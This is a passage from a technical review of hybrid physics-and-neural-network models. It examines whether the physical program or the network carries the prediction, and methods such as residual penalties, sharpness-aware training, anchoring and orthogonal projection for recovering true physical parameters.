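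Averaging over seeds can hide disagreement between runs. For example, three runs at θ = 1 and two at θ = 3.5 average exactly 2. Plotting every run avoids this problem and requires no extra runs. Even then, agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, as it is for ensembles of fitted functions, because all the runs share a network design and an optimiser. A profile likelihood is a more demanding test.

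### A wrong program as a control

The river studies used the Nonsense program as a control and found that a hybrid's accuracy was poor evidence for its program. But this test compares separately trained designs, so it does not show how a particular trained model computes its output. In the running example, replacing θx with θx² would leave the additive hybrid's fit perfect, so the straight line fails the control. Yet in the hybrid with θ = 2.3, the line carries nearly the whole prediction.

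The wrong program should contradict the claim being tested. Nonsense still conserves water, so its high score is evidence against the usual order of the stores but doesn't test conservation. A large loss of accuracy may mean that the wrong program obstructs the network rather than that the original one helps. Comparing both hybrids with a network that has no program distinguishes these possibilities, and Álvarez Chaves and colleagues recommend that baseline for hybrids generally.

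The same control helps check other measures. If a measure gives Nonsense a better score than the standard program, it does not measure how true a program is.

### Measuring how hard the network works

The river hybrids have no separate network contribution to weigh, so Álvarez Chaves and colleagues measured the network's activity instead. They reasoned that a network attached to the right program could leave the parameters constant, while one attached to a wrong program would have to keep changing them. Their measure is the differential entropy

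H = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx

where p is the density of the values that a parameter takes over time, after rescaling its permitted range to run from 0 to 1. A parameter that spreads evenly over the whole range has an entropy of 0. One that spreads evenly over a tenth of the range has an entropy of log 0.1, or −2.3 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A constant has an entropy of minus infinity. Lower values thus mean less variation.

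With several parameters, each day is a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. The density p is unknown, so the researchers estimated the entropy from the distance between each point and its kth nearest neighbour, where k is a small number chosen in advance. Short distances mean the points are close together, so the entropy is low.

Álvarez Chaves and colleagues first applied this to the simulated river whose true program was a single store with Q = S^β/k. All the models below fitted the flow almost perfectly, with scores of 0.99 or 1.00. The reported entropies are averages over five seeds.

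| Model | Entropy of the parameters (nats) | Entropy of the hidden states (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| True program with network | −17.5 | −43.9 |
| True program plus an unnecessary parameter, with network | −25.4 | −43.0 |
| Network alone | – | −24.5 |
| One linear store with overflow, with network | −7.2 | −21.1 |
| Two linear stores, with network | −4.8 | −16.1 |

Ranking by parameter entropy puts the program with an unnecessary parameter ahead of the true program, because the entropies of independent quantities add up and a nearly constant quantity has a strongly negative entropy. The network held the unnecessary parameter near zero, and that parameter alone had an entropy of −5.2 nats. A modeller could therefore improve a program's score just by adding parameters that do nothing.

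The researchers therefore turned to the hidden states, the internal numbers that an LSTM updates every day and uses to compute its output. Each network in the simulation had ten, all between −1 and 1, however many parameters the program had. A plain LSTM also has hidden states, so it can serve as a reference. The network attached to a program should be less active than a network working alone if the program supplies part of the prediction, and more active if the program hinders it. The true program ranked first on this measure, and the simulated hybrids, including four more described in an appendix, differed from the plain LSTM in the expected directions.

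The results for real rivers were much less orderly. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues picked five basins in which the hybrids predicted about equally well and gave every network 64 hidden states. In three of the basins the plain LSTM had the lowest entropy, so none of the programs seemed to help. In basin 5003 all three programs lowered the entropy. The standard program lowered it most, as a hydrologist would hope, but Nonsense lowered it more than the single bucket did. In basin 73014 Nonsense had the lowest entropy, and the standard program's was higher than the plain LSTM's.

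| Model | Median entropy over all basins (nats) |
|---|---|
| LSTM alone | −151.2 |
| Nonsense hybrid | −128.2 |
| SHM hybrid | −113.1 |
| Bucket hybrid | −111.0 |

The plain LSTM had the lowest entropy in 91 percent of the 671 basins, while the hybrid with the standard program had the lowest in only 8 basins. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues conclude that the programs mostly made the task harder. They acknowledge that this comparison is less fair than the simulated one, because some models predicted better than others across the full set of basins.

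Nonsense has the best median entropy of the three hybrids, so entropy fails the control as a measure of whether a program is true. The researchers explain that the network can easily reshape a row of stores into something workable, but has to correct a simple, rigid program constantly. They accept that low entropy can mean two things, which can only be distinguished by plotting the parameters. The program may be sound if the parameters are nearly constant, but the network has overwritten it if they vary in a way that changes what the stores do.

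In the published exchange with Álvarez Chaves and colleagues, a referee had objected that, because of equifinality, low entropy might mean only that the network had found a set of errors that offset one another. In the final paper, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues reply that entropy can distinguish between models that fit equally well. Entropy can rank such models, but in basin 73014 it ranked first the program whose soil store the network had bypassed, which is close to what the referee feared.

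Entropy also doesn't measure how much influence the network has. When the network could change only one of the standard program's eight parameters, its entropy was significantly higher than when it could change all eight, even though it had less control over the forecast and improved it less. The researchers suggest that this happened because the network had to correct the whole program through that one parameter.

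The referee also asked whether the results depended on the network's design. They may, because entropy depends on scale. Halving a network's 64 hidden states and doubling the weights applied to them could leave the forecast almost the same but lower the entropy by 64 · log 2, or about 44 nats. That is more than the gap between the medians of the plain LSTM and the Bucket hybrid. Keeping every state between −1 and 1 limits their size but doesn't fix their scale. Using the same training procedure for every model probably reduces the problem, but repeating the analysis with other network sizes would answer the question better.

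Guthke, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues (2026) argue in *Physics-constrained or physics-ignored?* that a network tends to overwrite the prescribed structure "silently", but that their workflow can detect this. The claim is reasonable for the workflow as a whole, which includes plotting the parameters and following the stores, but the entropy value alone would have missed the most important case.

### Changing an input whose effect is known

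A model may predict well under ordinary conditions and still respond wrongly when someone intervenes. *Hybrid² Neural ODE Causal Modeling and an Application to Glycemic Response* (Zou, Levine and colleagues, 2024) tested this with data from people with type 1 diabetes, who manage their blood glucose with insulin. The models predicted glucose for the 30 minutes after exercise from the preceding hours of insulin, food, heart rate, step and glucose data. After filtering, the data held 143 exercise sessions from 78 people.

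The program was a reduced version of the UVA/Padova simulator, which US regulators accept as a substitute for preclinical trials of artificial-pancreas algorithms. The researchers built three hybrids that gave the networks increasing freedom. In the most restricted, a network changed the program's parameters over time. The second also added a network's output to the rates of change. The freest kept only the program's list of which quantities affect which, and networks learned all the rates.

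Zou and colleagues then had each model simulate three versions of the same session and pick the one with the highest average glucose. The versions differed either in carbohydrate eaten (0, 50 or 100 grams) or in extra insulin (0, 2.5 or 5 units). No participant had received all three treatments, but the correct order is known from physiology, because more carbohydrate raises glucose and more insulin lowers it. Random guessing would be wrong 67 percent of the time.

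The hybrids generally predicted glucose better than either the simulator or the pure networks. When choosing between interventions, they made more errors the more freedom they had, and most of the eight hybrids and pure networks were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. In one simulation, the hybrid with the most freedom predicted the highest glucose for the version with no food, because it had learned that carbohydrate lowers glucose. People with diabetes often take insulin with a meal, so the data rarely show the effect of one without the other.

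A simulated example from the same paper makes the mechanism plain. The true equation is

dy/dt = −y + x₁ − x₂

and in the data x₂ is almost exactly 1.5x₁. Any equation of the form dy/dt = −y + ax₁ + bx₂ then fits almost equally well, provided that a + 1.5b = −0.5. The true values a = 1 and b = −1 satisfy this condition. So do a = −2 and b = 1, which reverse both effects. Forecasts for new data with the same correlation would be nearly identical, and only changing x₁ without x₂ would expose the error.

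Zou and colleagues then used the known rankings in training. They minimised (1 − α) times the prediction error plus α times a penalty for choosing the wrong intervention. Over a wide range of α, the hybrids made far fewer wrong choices on the diabetes data while their prediction error stayed about the same, so the wrong responses had not been necessary for accuracy. However, rankings used in training no longer provide an independent test. To partly address this, Zou and colleagues trained on carbohydrate and insulin separately and tested on combinations of the two, where the rankings also improved.

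An intervention test examines the whole hybrid, so passing it doesn't show that the program was responsible. The pure networks, which contain no program, also improved with the same training. A failure is ambiguous too, because the program itself can be wrong. The full UVA/Padova simulator, used alone, made some wrong choices because it lacks some of the processes that matter during exercise.

To learn whether the program explains the response, one has to make the same change in the program alone. In an additive hybrid, moving an input from a to b divides the response exactly:

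h(b) − h(a) = [f(b) − f(a)] + [g(b) − g(a)]

In *Adversarial Disentanglement by Backpropagation with Physics-Informed Variational Autoencoder* (2025), the program takes the position of a load as an input, but the network captured most of the effect of varying that position on the measured response. A test of the total response could still have come out right, and it would have been a mistake to credit the program's equation for that result.

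The table sets each measure against the two questions of faithfulness and truth.

| Measure | Which question it answers | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Run the program alone | Faithful | A constant offset or a missing term can make a useful program look useless |
| Compare the sizes of the parts | Faithful, if the parts add | Without the cross term, parts that cancel look like a dominant program and a smaller correction |
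| Measure case by case | Faithful, for those cases | Rare cases give uncertain estimates, and percentages break down when parts cancel |
| Refit from several seeds | True, but only as a check on whether the data single out θ | Shared starting values and training methods can produce agreement |
| Swap in a wrong program | True, as a check on whether accuracy supports the program | The network may reshape the wrong program, or the wrong program may obstruct the network |
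| Hidden-state entropy | Neither directly | A wrong program that is easy to bypass can score well |
| Change an input with a known effect | True, for the hybrid as a whole; faithful if one also tests the program alone | The network may produce the right response without the program |

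## Does penalising the residual keep the program in charge?

A modeller who finds that the network has taken over can change the way the hybrid is trained. In the running example every slope θ fits perfectly, but different slopes leave the network very different amounts to do. With x spread evenly between −1 and 1, the mean square of the network's output is

(θ − 2.3)²/3 + 0.006

This comes to 0.57 at θ = 1 but only 0.006 at θ = 2.3. One can therefore prefer the split with the smallest network output among those that fit the data. In practice, modellers add a penalty on the network output to the training loss.

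### The smallest residual that still fits

Yin and colleagues call their version of this idea APHYNITY. Their network sits inside the dynamics, dx/dt = f(x; θ) + g(x; φ), and training aims to solve a constrained problem:

minimise ‖g‖, subject to the hybrid reproducing every observed trajectory

Here ‖g‖² is the sum of the network's squared outputs at the states in the training data. If some θ lets the program reproduce the data without the network, the smallest possible g is zero and the network adds nothing.

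Suppose the trajectories are free of noise and recorded at every instant, so that they determine the total rate of change, F(x), at each state they pass through. Any split that fits them must have g = F − f, so making g small means choosing the program whose rates of change are nearest to F. A solution exists if at least one program is nearest, and it is unique if exactly one is. Several programs can be equally near, just as all points on a circle are equally near its centre.

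For distances measured by squared error, Yin and colleagues show that the nearest program is unique if the functions the program can produce form a closed, convex set. Convex means that the average of any two of these functions is also in the set, and closed means that the set includes its limits. The frictionless pendulum meets this condition, because averaging −ω₀² sin q for two values of ω₀ gives the same formula with a value in between. A program of the form sin(θx) does not, since the average of sin x and sin 3x is not a single sine wave. Its nearest program may still be unique, but the theorem does not guarantee it. The theorem is also about the function f, not its parameters, so it does not help to separate two parameters that enter the program only as a product.

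Training cannot enforce an exact fit, so APHYNITY approaches it in stages:

1. Solve the hybrid's equations from each observed starting state and measure the misfit, which is the total distance between the predicted and observed trajectories.
2. Adjust θ and φ by gradient descent to reduce ‖g‖ + μ · misfit, where μ is a positive weight.
3. Increase μ in proportion to the misfit that remains, and repeat.

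μ grows quickly while the forecasts are poor, which gives priority to the fit, and hardly changes once they are good. On one of the test systems, the parameter error was 2.3 percent with this schedule and 7.5 percent with μ fixed at 1.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on three simulated systems: the damped pendulum, a reaction–diffusion system and a damped wave. In the reaction–diffusion system, two chemicals spread over a surface and react with each other, and the incomplete program described only the spreading. The incomplete program for the wave lacked the damping. They also tested each hybrid with a complete program, so that the network had nothing to add. The table shows the average percentage error in the program's parameters.

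| System | What the program lacks | Program alone | Hybrid, no penalty | APHYNITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Friction | 13.2 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Reaction–diffusion | Reactions | 67.6 | 8.4 | 2.3 |
| Wave | Damping | 10.4 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Pendulum | Nothing | 0.45 | 4.65 | 0.39 |
| Reaction–diffusion | Nothing | 0.17 | 25.4 | 0.096 |
| Wave | Nothing | 1.38 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

With an incomplete program, most of the improvement in the estimates came from adding a network, whether or not it was penalised. For the pendulum, the penalty accounted for only half a percentage point of a nine-point gain. The penalty mattered most when the program was complete, because it prevented the network from making the estimates for the pendulum and the reaction–diffusion system much worse than the program's own. The penalty also improved forecasts. For reaction–diffusion with the incomplete program, the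 logarithm of the mean squared error was −1.26 for the program alone, −4.56 for the unpenalised hybrid and −5.10 for APHYNITY, the penalised hybrid.

Yin and colleagues suggest using the size of the trained network's output, ‖g‖², to judge how imperfect the program is. For the pendulum, ‖g‖² was 132 when the program lacked the friction term and 8.5 when it had it. A large value indicates that the program lacks something, but a small one shows only that the program can reproduce the data, which a false program can also do if its parameters can compensate for what it leaves out.

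### When the network does not simply add

In a hybrid such as h(x) = g(x, f(x)), the size of g is a poor measure of the network's contribution, because g is the whole prediction. Takeishi and Kalousis therefore penalise the gap between the hybrid and a program-only version, in which a trivial function replaces the network. If the network's input and output are the same kind of quantity, the replacement passes the program's output through unchanged. If they differ in dimension, as when the program computes an angle and the data are images, a linear map replaces the network. For an additive hybrid, the program-only version is f, the gap is g, and the penalty becomes the one that Yin and colleagues use.

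In Takeishi and Kalousis's generative models, a second network, the encoder, estimates the program's parameters for each data sequence. A small gap does not guarantee that its estimates are meaningful, so the two researchers also run the program alone with parameters they have chosen, and train the encoder to recover those parameters from the output. Real data contain effects that the program lacks, so the first stage of the encoder learns to turn a real sequence into what the program alone would have produced.

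They tested this on two systems. The first is a pendulum with friction and an external drive, both missing from the program. The second is heat that spreads along a line while a current carries it, and the program models only the spreading. The table gives mean absolute errors over 20 runs.

| Model | Pendulum: data | Pendulum: ω | Heat: data | Heat: diffusion coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 1.55 | 0.232 | 0.393 | 0.0103 |
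| Hybrid, no penalties | 0.370 | 1.04 | 0.0404 | 0.258 |
| Hybrid, all penalties | 0.363 | 0.229 | 0.0437 | 0.0095 |

The pendulum hybrids with and without the penalties reproduce the data about equally well, but the error in ω is more than four times as large without them. Leaving out only the gap penalty raised that error to 0.889, so this penalty accounted for most of the improvement on the pendulum. For the heat problem, dropping any one of the three penalties made the estimate at least four times worse.

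The parameter errors of the penalised hybrids are also almost the same as those of the program alone. A short calculation shows why.

### Which θ does the penalty select?

Take an additive hybrid with squared loss, a penalty λg² and a network that can represent any function. Write r = y − f(x; θ) for the program's error at some x. At that x the network has to minimise

(r − g)² + λg²

Setting the derivative with respect to g to zero gives −2(r − g) + 2λg = 0, so the best output is

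g = r/(1 + λ)

Putting this back into the loss leaves λr²/(1 + λ). Averaged over the data, the profile loss is

J(θ) = λ/(1 + λ) · mean of r(θ)²

The factor in front does not contain θ, so for every λ above zero, J is lowest at the θ that minimises the mean squared error of the program alone. Tuo and Wu defined θ as this closest-fitting value. At λ = 0 the factor is zero and the profile loss is again flat in θ. If the network learns only the average error at each x, noise in y adds a constant to J and does not change the θ that minimises it.

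In the running example, the penalty selects θ = 2.3 whatever its strength, although the spring's stiffness at small stretches is 2. The penalty makes θ unique, but θ equals the physical value only when the part of the system that the program leaves out is uncorrelated with the program's sensitivity to θ.

The strength of the penalty affects the fit instead. The network leaves a fraction λ/(1 + λ) of the program's error uncorrected, which is 1 percent for λ = 0.01 and half for λ = 1. A weak penalty fits better but makes the minimum in θ very shallow. With λ = 0.01, moving from θ = 2.3 to θ = 2 raises the loss by only 0.0003, so the starting values or the limits of a real network could easily determine the fitted θ. APHYNITY avoids settling on one compromise by slowly raising the weight on the misfit.

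The penalty improves faithfulness more, because it makes the program account for as much of the prediction as the fit allows, even when the program is false. Suppose the modeller had supplied θx³, a law with no linear term, for the same spring. Fitting with the penalty would give θ = 3.3, and the program would account for 88 percent of the output's mean square. A reader could then use the program to approximate the hybrid's predictions fairly well, but would get a wrong account of the spring.

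The same algebra applies to the gap penalty if the hybrid can represent any function of x. Minimising (y − h)² + λ(h − f)² over h gives h = (y + λf)/(1 + λ) and the same J(θ). This probably explains why Takeishi and Kalousis's penalised hybrids matched the program alone so closely. If the program-only version includes a trainable linear map, some of the ambiguity returns, because the map can undo any change in a parameter that only rescales the program's output, such as θ in θx.

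APHYNITY's estimates were far better than those of the program alone, which is consistent with the derivation because the two methods fit different quantities. Yin and colleagues fitted the program alone to whole trajectories, where the effect of a missing term builds up over time. Their penalty applies to rates of change, so it selects the θ that brings the program's rates of change closest to the true ones at the states in the data. For a lightly damped pendulum, that θ is nearly the true value.

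The states visited can also spoil the estimate. In an appendix, Yin and colleagues consider a heavily damped linear pendulum,

d²q/dt² = −2q − 2 dq/dt

with −aq as the program and q = e⁻ᵗ cos t as the observed motion, taking the starting angle as 1. They state that the smallest residual gives a = 2, the true stiffness. This is correct if angle and velocity are uncorrelated over the states that enter the norm. Along the motion itself they are strongly correlated, because the pendulum mostly falls back towards rest. The residual is (a − 2)q − 2 dq/dt, and minimising its square over the whole motion gives

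a = 2 + 2 · (∫ q (dq/dt) dt) / (∫ q² dt) = 2 + 2 · (−1/2)/(3/8) = −2/3

A negative stiffness would push the pendulum away from rest. Because a must be positive, the estimate would be at the lower limit of its range. Adding trajectories that start near rest with a high velocity would weaken the correlation, so the choice of experiments matters as much as the penalty.

*Deep Grey-Box Modeling With Adaptive Data-Driven Models* (2022) recommends not estimating θ at all in a first analysis and instead studying how the regulariser behaves, because a regulariser always returns some value of θ, whether or not that value means anything. In the running example, this would mean plotting the size of the network's output against θ. The curve has its minimum at 2.3, but at θ = 2 the network still supplies only 2 percent of the output's mean square. An engineer with independent reasons to believe in a stiffness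 of 2 would see that using this value adds little to the network's share of the output.

### Looking for a simple network instead of a small one

A gap penalty needs a program-only version of the hybrid, and how to build one may not be obvious when the model has several nested networks. Takeishi proposes a training method that does not depend on how the parts are joined. It assumes that a good θ leaves the network a task that is simple to describe.

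Simplicity here means that the weights need little precision. If the loss stays low when the weights change slightly, a rough description of them is enough, and the loss is said to have a flat minimum. If a wrong θ fits only because the network cancels the error with finely tuned weights, small changes will ruin the fit, and the minimum is sharp. Takeishi writes the quantity to minimise as

J(θ) − log V(θ)

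where J is the profile loss and V measures how large a share of the plausible weights comes close to the best loss at that θ. When J is flat, V breaks the tie.

Nobody can compute V for a large network, so the method uses sharpness-aware minimisation, which other researchers developed to make networks predict better on new data. Each training step has three parts:

1. Find the direction in which changing the network's weights raises the loss fastest, and move the weights a short distance ρ that way.
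2. Compute the gradients for both θ and φ at this worse point.
3. Return to the original weights and apply those gradients there.

This training favours weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss. In the first part, Takeishi perturbs only the network's weights. Flatness in θ would be undesirable because it would mean the data do not determine θ. On one pendulum task, perturbing θ as well made the parameter error ten times larger, but on several other tasks it made little difference.

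The experiments covered four simulated tasks and two using real measurements, with five random seeds each. The simulations were a pendulum, a reaction–diffusion system, a Duffing oscillator (a mass on a spring whose force is not proportional to the stretch) and a pendulum seen only in images. The measurements came from a small wind tunnel and a light tunnel built for testing such methods. The table gives the error in θ for a penalty on the network's weights, a penalty on its output (the norm for additive hybrids, the gap for the others) and Fisher SAM, a version of sharpness-aware training that scales the perturbation by the curvature of the loss.

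| Task | Reference value of θ | Weight penalty | Output penalty | Sharpness-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.667 | 0.0026 | 0.0004 | 0.0037 |
| Reaction–diffusion | 0.001 and 0.005 | 0.00007 | 0.00013 | 0.00028 |
| Duffing oscillator | 1 | 0.134 | 0.187 | 0.013 |
| Pendulum images | 0.667 | 0.129 | 0.117 | 0.050 |
| Wind tunnel | 0.7 | 0.695 | 0.044 | 0.019 |
| Light tunnel (similarity; 1 is best) | Nine values | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

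The wind tunnel task is the clearest example of models that predict about equally well but differ greatly in how accurately they recover the program's parameter. The task is to predict air pressure from the loads of two fans and the position of a hatch, and the program leaves out the hatch. Its one parameter must lie between 0 and 1, and the designers of the tunnel suggest 0.7. Plain training missed this value by 0.696, which put the parameter close to zero, while sharpness-aware training missed it by only 0.019. Their prediction errors were nearly equal, at 53.1 and 50.9. The gap penalty also came close to the suggested value, missing it by 0.044, so this task alone does not show that sharpness-aware training is necessary. The pendulum images are stronger evidence for it, because there the gap penalty was hardly better than plain training (0.117 against 0.122).

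On the simple pendulum, the norm penalty gave the best estimate of θ but raised the prediction error from 0.091 under plain training to 0.431. A strong penalty leaves much of the program's error uncorrected, as the factor λ/(1 + λ) implies. Takeishi notes that one can keep the estimated θ and retrain the network without the penalty, which should recover most of the lost accuracy. Sharpness-aware training did not need retraining on the simple pendulum, where its prediction error was 0.082. However, it predicted somewhat worse than plain training on the reaction–diffusion system, the pendulum images and the light tunnel.

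Takeishi points out an important weakness in these comparisons. For every method, the reported model is the one with the smallest error in θ, and choosing it requires knowing the true or reference value. The usual procedure, choosing by prediction error on held-out data, does not work because the model with the smallest prediction error often isn't the one with the smallest error in θ. The table therefore shows how well each method can do with a well-chosen setting. Someone with a new system and no reference value could not choose the setting this way, and might get a much worse estimate.

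### Why did the norm penalty fail on the Duffing oscillator?

The Duffing hybrid is additive, so the norm penalty should suit it, yet its estimate was off by 0.187. The derivation offers an explanation, which Takeishi does not give and which remains an inference. With v for the position, the simulated acceleration is

d²v/dt² = −v + v³

and the program is −θv, with a true θ of 1. This is close to the spring of the running example, except that it gets softer as it stretches. Applying the same least-squares formula to the accelerations gives

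θ = 1 − (mean of v⁴)/(mean of v²)

If the positions were spread evenly between −L and L, the penalty would select 1 − 0.6L². An error of 0.187 would then correspond to L = 0.56, a plausible range for this oscillator. The derivation also explains why tuning failed. Even the best λ gave a poor estimate, as expected if the least-squares value is the same for every λ. On the pendulum, the missing term is friction, which is nearly uncorrelated with the program's term, and the norm penalty gave the most accurate θ.

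If this explanation is right, the estimates should be below 1, and repeating the experiment with wider swings should lower them further. Takeishi reports the size of the error but not its direction, so we can't tell whether the estimates were below 1.

The success of sharpness-aware training on this task is harder to explain. A simple network for the running example is g = ax + bx³, with weights a and b. Raising θ and lowering a by the same amount leaves the hybrid's predictions unchanged, and adding the same disturbance to a and b in the original and shifted hybrids keeps their predictions equal. Every slope θ therefore has an equally flat minimum, and sharpness-aware training does not favour any of them. In a real network, any tendency to favour one slope must come from how the layers combine the weights, which is difficult to predict from the program's equations.

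The effect of penalising the weights themselves depends more obviously on the network's design. For this network, a very light penalty on a² + b² gives θ = 2, since a can then be zero. If the modeller builds the network from x and x³ − 0.6x instead, the same penalty gives θ = 2.3. Both versions can represent exactly the same functions, and the data don't favour either.

Takeishi derives a condition under which the method finds the correct θ, but does not claim that it always does. Roughly, a wrong θ must make the network's minimum sharper by enough to outweigh any improvement in fit the network gains by compensating for the error. The paper does not identify which systems meet this condition. Takeishi adds that without assumptions about how the data arose, neither this method nor the earlier ones are guaranteed to find the correct value, and that often no single value is correct.

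### Settling θ before the network starts

A modeller can also use the program alone to estimate θ and then keep training from moving it far. Hassaballa and Lazar (2026), in *PE-MHL*, first fit the program by ridge regression, which is least squares with a mild preference for small parameters. They then train the program and the network together with the loss

mean squared error + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

where θ₀ is the first estimate. The second term acts as an anchor.

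Their simplest test used noisy data from the curve sin²(x)(1 − x²), with a cubic polynomial as the program. Without the anchor, the combined model fitted the data well, but the polynomial and the network largely cancelled each other out. With the anchor, the polynomial kept its original shape and the network learned the remaining error. The test shows that anchoring can keep the two roles separate. However, the curve is not a cubic, so the polynomial had no true parameters to recover.

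Hassaballa and Lazar extend the idea by adding small networks one at a time. Each is trained on the error left by the earlier parts, while anchors keep those parts near their previous values. They prove that adding a network cannot raise the training error, provided that its output layer starts from a least-squares fit to the remaining error and training keeps the best result it finds. The proof does not show whether θ₀ is right. On a laboratory helicopter, most of the gain came from the first three networks.

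With an additive hybrid and an unrestricted network, training with an anchor λ‖θ − θ₀‖² returns exactly θ₀, the value the modeller supplied, for every λ above zero, rather than a compromise between θ₀ and the data. This happens because the network can fit the data perfectly at any θ, so the anchor is the only term that still depends on θ. If θ₀ came from fitting the program to the same data, training gives nearly the same θ as it would with the norm penalty. If θ₀ came from a separate experiment, such as measuring a spring on its own, the hybrid keeps that physical value. In the running example, an anchor at 2 holds the slope at 2 and leaves the network 0.5x³. Using an anchor and a norm penalty together produces a compromise, with θ between 2 and 2.3 depending on the two strengths.

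An even simpler method is to fit the program first, freeze its parameters θ, and then train the network on the remaining errors. For an additive hybrid with squared loss, the first step gives the same θ as the norm penalty, with no penalty strength to choose and no loss of accuracy in the second step. The program's role is also easy to state, because its forecast is the best its equations could give alone.

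Yin and colleagues object that correcting a program in a separate stage prevents the two parts from cooperating. Their results support this objection for differential equations. Fitting the program to trajectories first and then freezing it would have left the diffusion coefficients off by 67.6 percent, compared with 2.3 percent when both parts trained together. Fitting the program to rates of change instead would remove much of this bias, but one has to estimate those rates from the recorded states, which is unreliable when the records are noisy or far apart. When Yin and colleagues trained their hybrid on rates estimated this way, the diffusion coefficients were off by 12.6 percent, and the forecasts on all three systems were worse than when the hybrid trained on trajectories.

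## Can the residual be built so that it cannot imitate the program?

Penalties and anchors influence training, but the network can still represent everything the program can. A modeller can also restrict the network itself. For the straight-line program θx, this means building the residual so that it cannot contain any multiple of x, whatever its weights.

### Subtracting what the program could have supplied

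Suppose an engineer measures the spring at x = 1 and x = 2 and finds forces of 2.5 and 8. At these two points the program can produce only multiples of (1, 2). If the network's outputs there are g₁ and g₂, the closest multiple of (1, 2) is c · (1, 2), with

c = (1 · g₁ + 2 · g₂)/(1² + 2²)

Subtracting it leaves the part of the network's output that is orthogonal to the program:

| What the network learns | Outputs at x = 1 and 2 | c | Outputs after subtraction |
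|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5x³ | 0.5, 4 | 1.7 | −1.2, 0.6 |
| 2x + 0.5x³ | 2.5, 8 | 3.7 | −1.2, 0.6 |
| −8x + 0.5x³ | −7.5, −12 | −6.3 | −1.2, 0.6 |

The three networks that fitted equally well with slopes of 2, 0 and 10 all contribute the same amount after the subtraction. The program has to supply the remaining 3.7 and 7.4, so θ must be 3.7.

A program with several parameters works the same way as long as its output is a weighted sum of known terms, with the parameters as weights. Let Φ be a table with one row per measurement and one column per term, and let F list the network's outputs. The hybrid then uses

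F̃ = F − Φ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀF

The inverse exists if the data can tell the program's own parameters apart.

The subtraction does not reduce accuracy, because the program can add back whatever is subtracted from the network. For a new x, the hybrid keeps c at its training value and predicts θx + g(x) − cx. With g(x) = 0.5x³, this is 3.7x + 0.5x³ − 1.7x, which is the correct force at every x.

A short calculation also shows where θ comes from. The squared error is lowest in θ when Φᵀ(Y − Φθ − F̃) = 0, where Y lists the measurements. Since ΦᵀF̃ is zero, the network drops out and

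θ = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀY

This is the ordinary least-squares fit of the program alone. For static data, the projection therefore gives the same θ as the norm penalty and as fitting the program first and then freezing it.

### A controller for an X-ray machine

*Physics-Guided Neural Networks for Feedforward Control* (2022) introduced a softer version of the idea, which penalizes only the part of the network's output that the program could have produced. Kon, de Vos and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Precision Motion of an Interventional X-ray System*, tried it on a real X-ray machine used for imaging during surgery. A motor rotates the X-ray source and detector, and the controller must compute in advance the voltage needed for a planned movement.

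Kon and colleagues' program covers inertia, gravity and simple damping. It leaves out a cable that pulls tight at some angles and friction that changes with the machine's position. The gravity term depends nonlinearly on the centre of mass, so they fixed the centre of mass at the program's own best-fit value when they worked out which outputs the program could produce.

| Controller | Error in the voltage (RMS, V) | Network's contribution (RMS, V) |
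|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 0.321 | 0 |
| Hybrid without the penalty | 0.046 | 1.410 |
| Hybrid with the penalty | 0.038 | 0.325 |

The two hybrids fit about equally well, but the network contributes more than four times as much without the penalty. With the penalty, its contribution is almost exactly the size of the program's error. The least-squares result predicts this, since the penalized network should supply only what the program misses.

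On a movement outside the training data, the penalised hybrid cut the root-mean-square tracking error from 0.117 to 0.029 degrees. The largest error hardly changed (0.279 against 0.269 degrees), because both controllers tracked poorly just after a standstill. Kon and colleagues had no independent measurements of the mass or the damping, so their experiment is evidence that the program does its part of the computation, but not that its parameters are correct.

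### Can the experimenter make the projected value the true one?

Györök, Hoekstra and colleagues (2025), in *Orthogonal projection-based regularization for efficient model augmentation*, carried the penalty over to nonlinear system identification, the branch of engineering that builds models of machines from recorded inputs and outputs. Györök, Schoukens and colleagues (2025), in *Orthogonal-by-construction augmentation of physics-based input-output models*, then replaced the penalty with the built-in subtraction. They prove that if the hybrid fits noise-free data exactly, the error in θ is

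(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀΔ

where Δ lists the values of the missing terms at the measured points. For the spring it is 1.7, the gap between 3.7 and the true 2. As with the norm penalty, the error vanishes only when the missing terms are orthogonal to the program's terms on the data.

An experimenter can sometimes arrange this. In one simulation the true system was

y = 0.01 + u − 0.5u² + 0.1u³

and the program had only the terms in u and u³. Györök and colleagues drew 512 random inputs and then added the same inputs with their signs reversed. For each pair, u and u³ change sign while the missing terms do not, so their products cancel exactly. With a little measurement noise, the average error in the parameters was 0.009, against 0.195 for an ordinary additive hybrid, and the two predicted about equally well. When they instead drew inputs whose average was slightly off zero, by 0.01 against a spread of 0.3,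 the error settled at a fixed value however much data they added.

The spring example shows the trick's limits. The missing term, 0.5x³, has the same sign as x everywhere, so the products can never cancel, and every choice of measurements gives a θ above 2. We can easily check whether the network is orthogonal to the program because we have both, but checking whether the missing terms are orthogonal to the program requires knowing something about them. Györök and colleagues suggest using such knowledge to design the inputs, for example when engineers know that a drone's air resistance grows with the square of its speed.

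They also simulated a mass on a spring with friction that the program left out, and compared the built-in subtraction with the penalty and with an anchor to initial guesses of the parameters. As the penalty grew stronger, its parameter estimates approached those of the subtraction, with slightly worse predictions. With a weak penalty or a weak anchor, the parameters could end up far from their true values. The subtraction has no strength to choose. This matters because Takeishi found that prediction error is a poor guide to the setting that gives the best θ.

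Statisticians face the same problem in regression models that add readable terms to a neural network, such as a term for a patient's age added to a network that processes a scan. David Rügamer and colleagues developed orthogonalisation for such models. If age can be predicted from the scan, the projection assigns everything in the scan that varies linearly with age to the age term. This makes the age coefficient unique, but it no longer measures the effect of age among patients with identical scans.

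### When training also chooses the program's terms

The subtraction assumes a fixed list of terms. *OrthoReg* (Richter and Kilbertus, 2026) considers programs in which training selects the terms from a library of candidates, such as powers and sine waves. A penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients pushes most of them to zero, but it also shrinks the ones that remain, and the network can relearn what the shrinking removes.

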